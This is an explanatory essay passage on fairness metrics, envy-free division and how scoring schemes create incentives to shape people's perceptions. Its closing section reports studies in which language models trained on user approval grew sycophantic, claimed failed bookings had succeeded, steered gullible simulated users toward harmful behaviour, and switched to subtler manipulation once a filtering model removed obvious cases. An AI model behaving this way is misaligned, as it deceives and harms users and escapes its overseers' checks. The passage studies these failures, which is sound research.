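If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every positive prediction is correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, those base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The predictive parity column of the worked example has the same pattern, with false positive rates of 30% and 13.3%.

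A designer who replaces perceived fairness with an allocation metric therefore still has to choose which one. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 109 outcome fairness metrics, more than 20 of them widely used. Nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on just one.

The choice can be expensive. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with records of who later defaulted, to model a lender that makes a profit on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They calculated the lender's profit under several rules, as a share of the maximum it could earn:

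| Rule | Profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone, ignoring race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. Equalized odds required two cutoffs for each racial group and a random draw for anyone whose score fell between them. As in Diamond's example, some applicants would win or lose by chance, but this draw is meant to equalize error rates across groups.

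### What the metrics leave out

Hardt and colleagues call a measure oblivious if it depends only on the decisions, the groups and the true outcomes. Demographic parity and equalized odds are oblivious, so with two groups and yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can check them using only eight counts. Envy-freeness needs different data because it depends on how people value each other's shares.

Suppose two banks each receive the 200 applications in the worked example and refuse the same 100 people. One bank gives each person it refuses a hearing and honest reasons, while the other never replies to them.

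| | Bank with hearings and reasons | Bank that never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 48 accepted, 12 refused | 48 accepted, 12 refused |
| Group A, unqualified | 8 accepted, 32 refused | 8 accepted, 32 refused |
| Group B, qualified | 32 accepted, 8 refused | 32 accepted, 8 refused |
| Group B, unqualified | 12 accepted, 48 refused | 12 accepted, 48 refused |
| True positive rate in both groups | 80% | 80% |
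| False positive rate in both groups | 20% | 20% |

Any metric calculated from these counts gives the two banks the same score. The counts would change if hearings led the first bank to correct some of its mistakes. If it reversed 3 of its 12 mistaken refusals in group A and 2 of its 8 in group B, both true positive rates would rise to 85%. But the other bank could get the same improvement from better data, without holding any hearings. A hearing affects these metrics only if it changes a decision.

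Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, also argue that formal metrics may miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Luo and colleagues observe that researchers have few standard metrics for procedural fairness, and that interactional fairness is hard to measure because it depends on whether people feel respected and understand the information a system gives them. Most metrics measure outcomes partly because outcomes are easier to count.

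The eight counts also omit the reasons for a decision. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary scoring systems to show this. One adjusts people's scores using their group, or a stand-in for it such as the language they speak at home. The other uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object more to the first system, but the researchers chose the numbers so that the scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution in both, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. Even the full data on applicants would not distinguish them without assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating their own condition proves whether a system is fair. They recommend using it to find possible problems that need further investigation.

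### Which metric fits people's judgments

A metric that ignores whether people get a hearing or reasons could still track perceived fairness if people cared mostly about outcomes for groups. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) made an early attempt to find out which metric fits people's judgments. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge algorithms that predict reoffending, and another 100 to judge algorithms that predict skin cancer.

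Each question showed ten invented people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why. After each answer, a program selected the next question to identify as quickly as possible which of four metrics best matched the participant's choices. The metrics were demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). The program needed at most 20 questions per person, whereas random selection would have needed hundreds.

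Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants fit no metric well. The researchers had preregistered a different prediction, that most people would prefer equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

Several limitations weaken this evidence for demographic parity. The four options did not include equalized odds. Demographic parity is also the easiest metric to judge by eye, because it requires counting only predictions, not true outcomes, and this ease may have influenced participants' choices. Srivastava and colleagues tested this in a smaller study that displayed the rates for each metric. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, so convenience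 may explain part of the original cancer result. Participants also judged only which of two algorithms was more discriminatory, so their answers don't show that they considered the other fair.

The most popular metric varies across later surveys. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. They explained four metrics and asked which was most appropriate for hiring, a school art prize and an employee award. The metrics were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", under which each group gets the same number of favourable decisions whatever its size.

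The most popular choice was generally equalized odds in China, quantitative parity in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. Choices varied more by country than by gender or religion. Only 30% to 40% of respondents chose the same metric in all three scenarios.

The metrics were hard to understand. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents and only 241 in France. They suggest that French respondents may have been familiar with policies that aim for balanced numbers, but that some may have chosen quantitative parity because it was the simplest option or the first on the list. The English questionnaire printed with the paper also describes demographic parity in the words used for quantitative parity. This is harmless if it is a copying error in the appendix,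 but if American respondents saw the same text, their choices between those two metrics mean little.

Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit rating model by choosing which features to protect, which metric to apply to each and how much inequality to accept. Participants wanted to protect many features beyond those in anti-discrimination law, and they chose different metrics for different features. They also set stricter limits than experts usually do (a common limit is a difference of 10 percentage points between groups), and some preferred to design their own metrics. The sample was too small to estimate how common these preferences are, but the results suggest that a survey asking people to pick one metric from a short list may force a choice they would not otherwise make.

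### When people accept unequal results

Some people think that a system should reflect differences between groups instead of removing them. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied when this happens. Participants read about a cancer prediction system for two groups of patients, called Race A and Race B. In some questions they also learned how accurate a model was when its developers trained it on one race alone. They then rated the fairness of three final systems on a scale from 1 to 7. If the separate models were right for 88% of Race A and 78% of Race B, the options were:

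- 88% accuracy for both races;
- 83% accuracy for both races;
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate. When they had no information about separate models, they preferred equal accuracy at the higher level. When the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 points, participants rated the unequal system highest on average. They rated it significantly higher than equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain.

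That last comparison is surprising, because a system with 88% accuracy for both races is just as good for Race A and better for Race B. Tong and colleagues think participants used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for Race B, although the question presented this as fact.

Participants' ratings also depended on the amount of training data. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, participants usually rated the unequal system as the fairest. A lack of data couldn't explain why the model did worse on Race A, so participants may have concluded that cancer was harder to predict in that group. Their judgments depended on what they thought had caused the difference, and oblivious metrics omit that information.

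Tong and colleagues recruited these participants through a university computer science department, graduate residences and LinkedIn groups about data science, so they were not typical of the public. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. The survey ran between November 2023 and January 2024 and began with 380 people, but 186 did not finish and the researchers excluded others who answered too quickly or inconsistently. People with less training might interpret a shortage of data differently.

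The study also tested equal accuracy, which differs from both demographic parity and equalized odds. In the worked example, the bank that satisfies equalized odds and the bank that satisfies demographic parity each decide correctly for 80 of the 100 applicants in each group, so someone who judged them only by accuracy would rate them the same.

### The effect of one's own result

None of these participants were judging a decision about themselves. By contrast, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm had either awarded or denied them a "Master" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. They had invented the algorithm and assigned passes and failures at random, and revealed this only at the end.

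Before seeing their results, participants saw a table of the algorithm's error rates for different groups. Half saw nearly equal rates of around 6%, while the other half saw large differences, such as 0.7% for white people and 6.4% for Asian people. Everyone had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. They later rated the algorithm's fairness on six questions, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 7.

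Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. The estimates from Wang and colleagues imply the following ratings for someone who had expected to pass:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal error rates | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Unequal error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

A biased algorithm that passed someone therefore got a higher rating than an unbiased one that failed them. Workers reacted this way even though the researchers had shown them the error rates and checked that they understood the description. The result depends partly on how much bias the table showed, and more extreme bias might have mattered more. The hiring experiment by Ochmann and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

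Group bias still matters for average ratings despite the size of the personal effect, because information about error rates can affect everyone who reads it, while a changed decision affects one person. On these estimates, equalizing the error rates would raise the average rating about as much as passing 38 more people in every hundred.

The penalty for unequal error rates depended on how the algorithm was presented, even though the error rates in the table were the same in each case. Publishing details about the algorithm made the penalty about half a point larger. The penalty was about a point smaller when participants read that an in-house team, instead of an outside company, had built the algorithm.

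Lindermayr and colleagues conclude from research of this kind that a fair system must pass both a formal check and an assessment by the people it decides about. Their framework is still early and has no data of its own. The result each person receives could also influence their assessment.

Whether the weak link between metrics and ratings is a problem depends on why a bank adopted the metric. Equal error rates are a poor surrogate for perceived fairness, because a bank has to refuse some applicants, and treating groups equally doesn't remove the effect of refusal on their ratings. If the bank instead thinks that equal treatment of groups matters in itself, ratings from refused or accepted applicants aren't evidence of whether the metric has succeeded. The bank then needs another argument for choosing one metric over the rest, since the surveys disagree about which metric people prefer and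 no bank can satisfy every metric when base rates differ.

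## Envy-freeness

A division of goods is envy-free if no one prefers another person's share to their own. The economist Duncan Foley introduced the condition in 1967. Designers who use it don't have to decide which groups to compare or which error rates to equalize, but they do need to find out how much each person values each share. Those valuations are easier to change than a record such as a bank's count of loans.

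### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a laptop, a desk and a monitor. Each of them spreads 100 points over the goods to show how much they value them:

| | Laptop | Desk | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Ben | 40 | 35 | 25 |

Write v(i, j) for the value that person i places on person j's share, found by adding up i's points for the goods in it. The division is envy-free if, for every pair of people i and j:

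v(i, i) ≥ v(i, j)

If Ana gets the laptop and Ben gets the rest, Ana values her share at 60 points and his at 40. Ben also values his share at 60 and hers at 40, so neither envies the other. If Ana also gets the monitor, Ben values his share at 35 and hers at 65, so he envies her. Each person compares the two shares using only their own points, so no one has to work out whether 60 points mean as much to Ben as to Ana.

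In Diamond's example, neither person would prefer the other's prospects before the coin toss, but afterwards whoever goes without the good will envy the other. A designer has to choose whether to apply envy-freeness to chances or to results.

### Envy-freeness up to one good

Because envy-free divisions of whole goods may not exist, theorists have developed weaker conditions. The best known is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). It allows Ben to envy Ana as long as his envy would disappear if one good were missing from her share. For every pair i and j, there must be some good g in j's share such that:

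v(i, i) ≥ v(i, j without g)

The removal is hypothetical. An EF1 division always exists, and a simple way to find one is to let people take turns choosing. If Ana goes first, she takes the laptop, Ben takes the desk and Ana takes the monitor. This is the division in which Ben envies Ana, but it satisfies EF1 because he values her share without the laptop at only 25.

Taking turns generally limits Ben's envy because he always chooses before Ana's next turn. He therefore values each of his choices at least as much as the good she takes next, and only her first choice can make him envious. In this case, Ben still values Ana's share at 30 points more than his own, although an envy-free division was available.

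EF1 can be even weaker in larger groups. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three people and six goods. Each person values their own share at 2 and each of the other shares at 5. The division satisfies EF1 because every envied share contains one good worth 4 to the person who envies it. But each of the six comparisons requires removing a different good, so together they remove all six goods. A different division would give each person goods worth 8, with no envy.

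A stricter condition, strong EF1, requires each share to contain one good whose removal would end everyone's envy of that share. The six-good example fails this condition. Taking turns picking goods satisfies it, because removing the first good a person picked ends everyone else's envy of that person's share.

### Hiding goods

Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues proposed another approximation, envy-freeness up to k hidden goods (HEF-k). It requires a set S of at most k goods such that, for every pair i and j:

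v(i, i) ≥ v(i, j without the goods in S)

People can see all of their own goods but not the hidden goods in other people's shares. If k is 0, HEF-k is the same as envy-freeness.

Suppose Ana has the laptop and the monitor, and someone hides the laptop from Ben. He values the monitor he can see at 25 and his own desk at 35, so the division satisfies HEF-1. But he values Ana's full share at 65, so he would still envy her if he knew she had the laptop. With only two people, hiding it works only if Ben doesn't know about the laptop or believes it went elsewhere. Otherwise he could work out that Ana has it.

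Hosseini and colleagues show that n people can always find a division that requires hiding at most n − 1 goods. They also simulated divisions among 5 to 10 people and found that hiding three goods or fewer was often enough, even where envy-free divisions were unlikely. They use the number of hidden goods, k, to measure how far a division is from being envy-free, but k doesn't reflect how large the envy is. Ben's division requires hiding only one good, yet it leaves him with barely half of what he thinks Ana has.

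A planner can have legitimate reasons to keep shares private. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Maximin-Aware Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, mention anonymity and online platforms that assign tasks to a great many unrelated people. Under their condition, each person values at least one other person's share no more than their own, however the planner divides the other goods. People can therefore be sure of this without seeing the other shares. With two people, this is the same as ordinary envy-freeness, because Ana must have everything that Ben doesn't. The division that leaves Ben with only the desk would fail.

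### An experiment with hidden goods

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2023), in *Hide, Not Seek*, tested whether hiding goods makes people less likely to reject their share. They recruited 360 people on Mechanical Turk, 120 in each of three conditions. Participants imagined being in a pirate crew whose captain had divided some treasure. In each of twelve questions, they could keep their share or swap it for another pirate's entire share. The researchers set the value of each good and paid a bonus to anyone whose shares were worth enough in total.

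In two conditions, participants saw everyone's goods, divided according to strong EF1 or ordinary EF1. In the third, the divisions satisfied HEF-k with k equal to 0, 1 or 2, and participants learned that missing goods could be in other pirates' boxes or lost at sea. The researchers measured perceived unfairness by the swap rate, the share of questions in which participants swapped. The table shows the swap rate in the HEF-k condition divided by the rate in each of the other two.

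| Questions | Compared with strong EF1 | Compared with EF1 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Swapping would have paid | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Keeping the share was best | 4.54 | 0.51 (not significant) |

The figures for all questions exaggerate the effect of hiding goods. At least three of the twelve questions in the HEF-k condition had no hidden goods and were truly envy-free, so participants had no reason to swap. The researchers had also chosen EF1 divisions that were far from envy-free, which gave participants in that condition more reasons to swap. A better comparison uses only the questions where swapping would have given participants a more valuable share. On those questions, people in the HEF-k condition swapped about a third as often as people who could see everything, so they more often kept the less valuable share.

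Hiding goods also made people worse at recognizing a good share. When keeping their share was best, participants in the HEF-k condition swapped about four and a half times as often as those in the strong EF1 condition. Participants in the strong EF1 condition were about 50 times as likely to swap when swapping was better for them as when it wasn't, while those in the HEF-k condition were less than 4 times as likely. If we judge hiding goods the way we judge explanations, by whether people can tell fair from unfair, it made participants less informed.

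Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information promotes perceived fairness, but they did not ask participants to rate fairness. Someone who keeps a share may think it is fair, or may not want to gamble on what another box contains. One participant in the HEF-k condition called never swapping "a no brainer". A participant who could see all the goods wrote that they wouldn't swap in real life because it would be unfair to the other person. People can therefore keep a share they consider unfair, or swap one they consider fair.

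The conditions also differed in who could take part. Everyone in the strong EF1 condition needed a 95% approval rating and at least 1,000 approved tasks. To attract enough workers, the researchers relaxed these requirements for 100 of the 120 people in each of the other conditions. The difference between the groups is probably too large for recruitment alone to explain, but the uneven recruitment makes the exact ratios less reliable.

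### True, reported and inferred valuations

Unlike the pirates' valuations, Ben's can change. Suppose Ana still has the laptop and the monitor. Ben's points add up to 100, so he envies her unless he gives the desk at least 50 points. He originally gave it 35. If a program persuades him to give it 51, he values Ana's share at 49 and the division counts as envy-free, although he still has only the desk. Envy-freeness therefore replaces perceived fairness less completely than the group metrics do, because its inputs include people's opinions.

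If the program truthfully told Ben that the desk adjusts to a height that would help his bad back, his new valuation of 51 may be closer to what the desk is worth to him. If the program made this up, 51 is further from the desk's true value to him. The division passes in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know how Ben would value the desk if he were well informed, which is as hard to observe as his sense of fairness.

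In practice, a program has to use valuations that people report or that it infers from their behaviour. Reported valuations can be wrong even when nobody tries to influence them. Lee and Baykal's *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017) studied people using Spliddit, a website that applies fair division algorithms to problems such as sharing rent or chores. Some participants tried to report their preferences accurately. Others adjusted their numbers to get what they wanted most, to help somebody else or to avoid competing for the same thing. These strategies didn't always work, because the result also depended on what the others entered.

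The website's design also affected the numbers. When dividing chores, users had to compare every other chore with one chosen at random, which could distort the answers of anyone with strong feelings about that chore. When dividing goods, everyone had the same number of points to distribute, so people who hardly cared about the outcome had as much influence as people who cared a great deal.

A program can infer people's valuations instead of asking for them. It might estimate that Ben would give the desk 55 points because he has spent hours looking at desks online. But he might have been looking on a colleague's behalf, or because the program kept showing him desks. He also can't correct the estimate if he never sees it. A designer who can choose between two plausible models, one that estimates 45 points and one that estimates 55, can decide whether the division passes the envy-freeness test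 without speaking to Ben.

| Source of the valuation | Desk | Laptop and monitor | Does the unequal division pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's original valuation | 35 | 65 | No |
| Ben's report after the program persuades him | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| The program's estimate from his browsing | 55 | 45 | Yes |

How much this matters depends on the program's other goals. Spliddit's algorithm for goods chooses the division that maximises the product of people's valuations of their own shares. With the original valuations, giving Ana only the laptop scores 60 × 60 = 3,600, while giving her the monitor as well scores 75 × 35 = 2,625. If Ben now reports 51 for the desk, 30 for the laptop and 19 for the monitor, the first division scores 60 × 70 = 4,200 and the second 75 × 51 = 3,825, so the algorithm would still give Ben the monitor. Persuading him is more useful to a program that favours Ana for some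 other reason and only needs the division to be envy-free.

### Versions for classifiers

Banks and employers usually make decisions with a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as "accept" and "refuse". Envy-free classification requires that no one would prefer the decision someone else receives, or that person's chances of each decision, to their own. This requirement can work when people want different things, for example when a program chooses which job advertisements to show them.

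Loans are more difficult because almost every applicant wants one. A refused applicant envies every accepted applicant, so the bank can avoid envy only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan. It would then have to ignore who is likely to repay.

Preference-based fairness compares groups instead of individuals. One version, preferred treatment, asks whether either group would do better under the rule that the bank uses for the other. Suppose the bank has separate rules for groups A and B, each with 100 applicants:

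| | Under the rule for A | Under the rule for B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to group A | 56 | 50 |
| Loans to group B | 40 | 44 |

Each group gets more loans under its own rule than it would under the other group's, so the bank satisfies preferred treatment, even though giving one group 56 loans and the other 44 violates demographic parity. A second version, preferred impact, requires that each group do at least as well as it would under a rule that satisfies parity. If the bank's alternative were to give each group 42 loans, both groups would do better under the separate rules.

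An auditor can check these conditions without asking applicants about their preferences, because the conditions assume that everyone wants a loan. That makes the result harder to influence, but the assumption can be wrong. An applicant might prefer to be refused a loan she can't afford, yet the loan would still count as a benefit. The conditions also don't rule out envy between individuals, since the 44 refused applicants in group A could still envy the 56 who got loans.

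### Equality and envy

Even with accurate valuations, an envy-free division can seem unfair. Ordinary envy often involves comparing how well off two people are, whereas envy-freeness depends on how each person values the two shares, and these comparisons can conflict. If Ben gets the laptop and Ana gets the rest, each values their own share at 40, so the division is equal. But each values the other's share at 60, so both would rather swap.

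An allocation can also be envy-free but unequal. Suppose Ben had valued the laptop at 20, the desk at 45 and the monitor at 35. If Ana got the laptop and Ben got the rest, his share would be worth 80 to him and hers would be worth 60 to her. Neither would want to swap, but someone who cares about equality might object that Ben does better.

Herreiner and Puppe (2009), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, studied which comparison matters more by letting small groups bargain freely over how to divide goods. They found that comparisons between people dominated, and that envy-freeness had an effect only where other fairness criteria didn't apply. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues caution against assuming that this also holds when people judge a division alone, because people who negotiate face to face care about how they look to each other, which may favour equality.

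Lee and Baykal found a similar concern for equality among Spliddit's users. In their first study, 55 people in 20 groups used the website to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. On a scale from 1 to 7, 30% rated the fairness of their own result at 4 or below, and 36% rated the group's result that low. About two thirds considered an even distribution essential, and some objected even when they had gained from an uneven one. Most participants still found the results at least somewhat fair, and the average ratings were about 5.

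### Discussing and adjusting a division

Lee and Baykal then compared the website with ordinary discussion. They divided 103 people into 33 groups and gave each group a list of chores to do in a laboratory kitchen, such as washing dishes and mopping the floor. Some groups used Spliddit to assign the chores, while others had up to ten minutes to agree among themselves. The participants then rated the fairness of the assignments from 1 to 7:

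| | Spliddit | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Own chores | 4.76 | 6 |
| Whole group's chores | 4 | 6 |

Participants who had talked to each other said they knew what others wanted and people had volunteered for their chores. One who ended up with more work still considered it fair because they had chosen it. But people who usually led group discussions rated the result of discussion as much fairer, while less influential people rated the two methods similarly. Discussion may seem fairer partly because confident people can shape the result.

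The experiment is also only indirect evidence about envy-freeness. Spliddit promises that everyone who uses its chore tool will consider their workload equal, which is a different condition. Lee and Baykal measured how fair the assignments seemed but didn't compare how much envy each method produced.

In Lee, Jain and colleagues' *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), 71 people in 23 groups used Spliddit's tool for goods to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues describe these divisions as EF1. Participants first saw the algorithm's division, then an explanation with a table of everyone's valuations, and finally a version of the table in which they could change who got what. They rated the division's fairness after each stage.

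The explanation had mixed effects. Some people had felt sorry for a group member but changed their minds when they saw that this person had wanted the items. Others had assumed that everyone got their first choice and lowered their ratings when they saw that some people had done much worse. The table also showed how differently people had used their points. One participant complained that two members of the group had spread their points and received two items each, while a third had received only one.

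Ratings rose once people could change the division, although only 22% of the groups changed it. Several people tried other combinations and concluded that the algorithm's division was hard to improve on. Others valued hearing why someone wanted an item, for example as a snack for a flight. The last stage combined discussion with the chance to make changes, so the study can't show which of the two raised the ratings. Because every group went through the stages in the same order, people may also have become more favourable by spending longer on the problem.

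Even with this freedom, participants sometimes hesitated to contradict the numbers. In one group, a participant wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. After a third person pointed out how much the giver's score would fall, the group left the division unchanged. The table also shifted responsibility from the algorithm to its users. Some participants concluded that anyone unhappy with the result had only themselves to blame for the points they had entered.

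Lee and colleagues warn that if designers learn that transparency lowers ratings among people who get less, they could either treat those people better or show them less information. Hiding the laptop from Ben would be an example of showing less information.

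## Whether a metric target removes the incentive to shape perceptions

If openness lowers ratings, a designer has an incentive to hide information. A program can have the same kind of incentive without anyone intending it. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when influencing it is a means to a higher score. To find out whether a program has this incentive on perceived fairness, a designer has to trace how the program's decisions can affect its score.

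### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The diagram marks the agent's decision and its utility, the score the agent maximizes. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

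Analysts traditionally used influence diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems that maximize a given score. An earlier version, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness also affects attendance, so the lecturer would benefit from controlling it, but can't. The lecturer therefore has an incentive to influence attendance but not illness.

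The general rule is that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it has a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forwards, of this form:

decision → … → X → … → utility

The part of the path before X means that the agent can influence X, and the part after X means that X can affect the score. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible. Without a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are.

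With actual numbers, one can test for the incentive directly. Let U be the score when the agent makes its best decision, and let X_d be the value that X would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal way of deciding, some d gives:

expected U with X set to X_d ≠ expected U

Everything except X still follows from the agent's real decision. Suppose the lecturer's best choice is to keep the lecture offline. We then imagine that the lecture stays offline but students attend as they would have if it were online. If their test results would be worse, the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance.

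### Two ways to score the same program

Suppose a bank's program chooses both an allocation of loans and the letter that tells applicants about it. However the bank scores the program, the diagram includes these arrows:

- from the decision to the allocation and to the letter;
- from the allocation and from the letter to perceived fairness;
- from perceived fairness to the applicants' ratings;
- from the allocation to the bank's earnings, and from the earnings to the score.

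If the bank also rewards high ratings, an arrow runs from the ratings to the score. This completes two paths through perceived fairness, so the AI can raise its score by making fairer allocations or by writing more persuasive letters.

If the bank instead scores the program on demographic parity, the arrow from the ratings to the score disappears. A new path runs from the allocation through the parity gap (the difference between the groups' approval rates) to the score. The allocation and the letter still affect perceived fairness, but perceived fairness no longer affects the score. By the path criterion, the program therefore has no instrumental control incentive on perceived fairness.

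This argument holds only if the letter cannot affect the metric. But a letter can affect envy-freeness by changing the valuations the bank uses to calculate it.

### Four options

An invented example of a bank's lending program shows what each score rewards. The program can approve both groups at the same rate, or skew approvals so that the rates differ by 0.2, which adds 0.5 to the bank's earnings. It can also send either a plain letter or a persuasive one that makes the decision sound fairer without helping applicants judge it. The average ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

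| Allocation and letter | Rating | Earnings | Rating + earnings | Earnings − 10 × parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, plain | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Equal, persuasive | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Skewed, plain | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 | −1.5 |
| Skewed, persuasive | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | −1.5 |

A program that maximizes ratings plus earnings skews the allocation and sends the persuasive letter, for a score of 5.5. If the bank bars persuasive letters, the program can't manipulate ratings and chooses the equal allocation, which scores 4.6 compared with 4.1 for the skewed one. Persuasion changes the choice because it adds 1.4 points to the rating of the skewed allocation but only 0.6 to the rating of the equal one.

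The direct test confirms the incentive to shape perceptions. If we keep the skewed allocation and its earnings but set perceived fairness to what it would have been with a plain letter, the score falls from 5.5 to 4.1.

Under the parity score, the equal allocation scores 0 and the skewed one scores −1.5. The weight here is ten, but any weight above 2.5 would favor the equal allocation, because the penalty for a gap of 0.2 would exceed the 0.5 gained by skewing. The two letters score the same, so persuasion does not raise the program's score.

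The program also gains nothing from honesty. Suppose including honest reasons in the letter lowered the score by 0.1, perhaps because an employee has to check them. The equal allocation would then score −0.1 with reasons and 0 without, so the program would leave them out. Under the ratings score, reasons that raised the rating by 0.3 would have more than made up for the deduction, although the persuasive letter would still have scored higher. When ratings no longer affect the score, the program loses its incentive to explain decisions as well as its incentive to manipulate applicants. How much applicants lose depends on what reasons and a hearing are worth to them apart from the decision.

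### What happens when models train on approval

The path criterion can't show whether real systems exploit a path or how strongly. The best evidence comes from language models whose training rewards them for people's approval.

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get one. They combined its predictions with scores from models that rated helpfulness and safety, and used the result as the reward for a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

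| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in actual Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. The retrained versions picked up this pattern and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Their tone also became more cheerful. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

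Love reactions are rare, so a 28% increase is a rise from about 10 to about 13 per 10,000 messages. The significance tests also treat every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, which makes the smaller increase (p = 0.034) less certain than it appears. The experiment is evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's manner, but not that it leads to deception, and some users may have enjoyed the new tone. But users gave more love reactions to replies that scored lower on helpfulness, so better help probably doesn't explain the increase.

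Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did find deception in simulations, which they describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried, or to talk the user out of the trip. Similarly, a loan applicant can't see what a letter leaves out.

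The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

In a scenario resembling therapy, only 2% of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else proper advice. Descriptions of the 2% included hints that they were gullible, but the model also learned to target such users without those hints. Its scores barely changed on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them inappropriately). A bank that monitored only average behaviour could miss this kind of manipulation.

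The simulated users rewarded manipulation because the researchers had instructed them to. The study therefore supports the claim that models can learn to find and exploit weaknesses in the feedback they are trained on, but it is not evidence of how common those weaknesses are in real people.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why a small bias in feedback can have a large effect. Training usually rewards a model for high scores while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealized case, the best response to this trade-off is:

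new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how strongly training weights the reward. In the bank example, suppose the allocation is equal and the original program writes persuasive letters half the time. A persuasive letter scores 0.6 more, so training multiplies the odds of a persuasive letter by e^(0.6β). The share of persuasive letters rises from 50% to about 65% with β = 1, and to about 95% with β = 5.

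Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models, which predict the responses people will prefer. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave agreement a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a model more honest where people reward correction.

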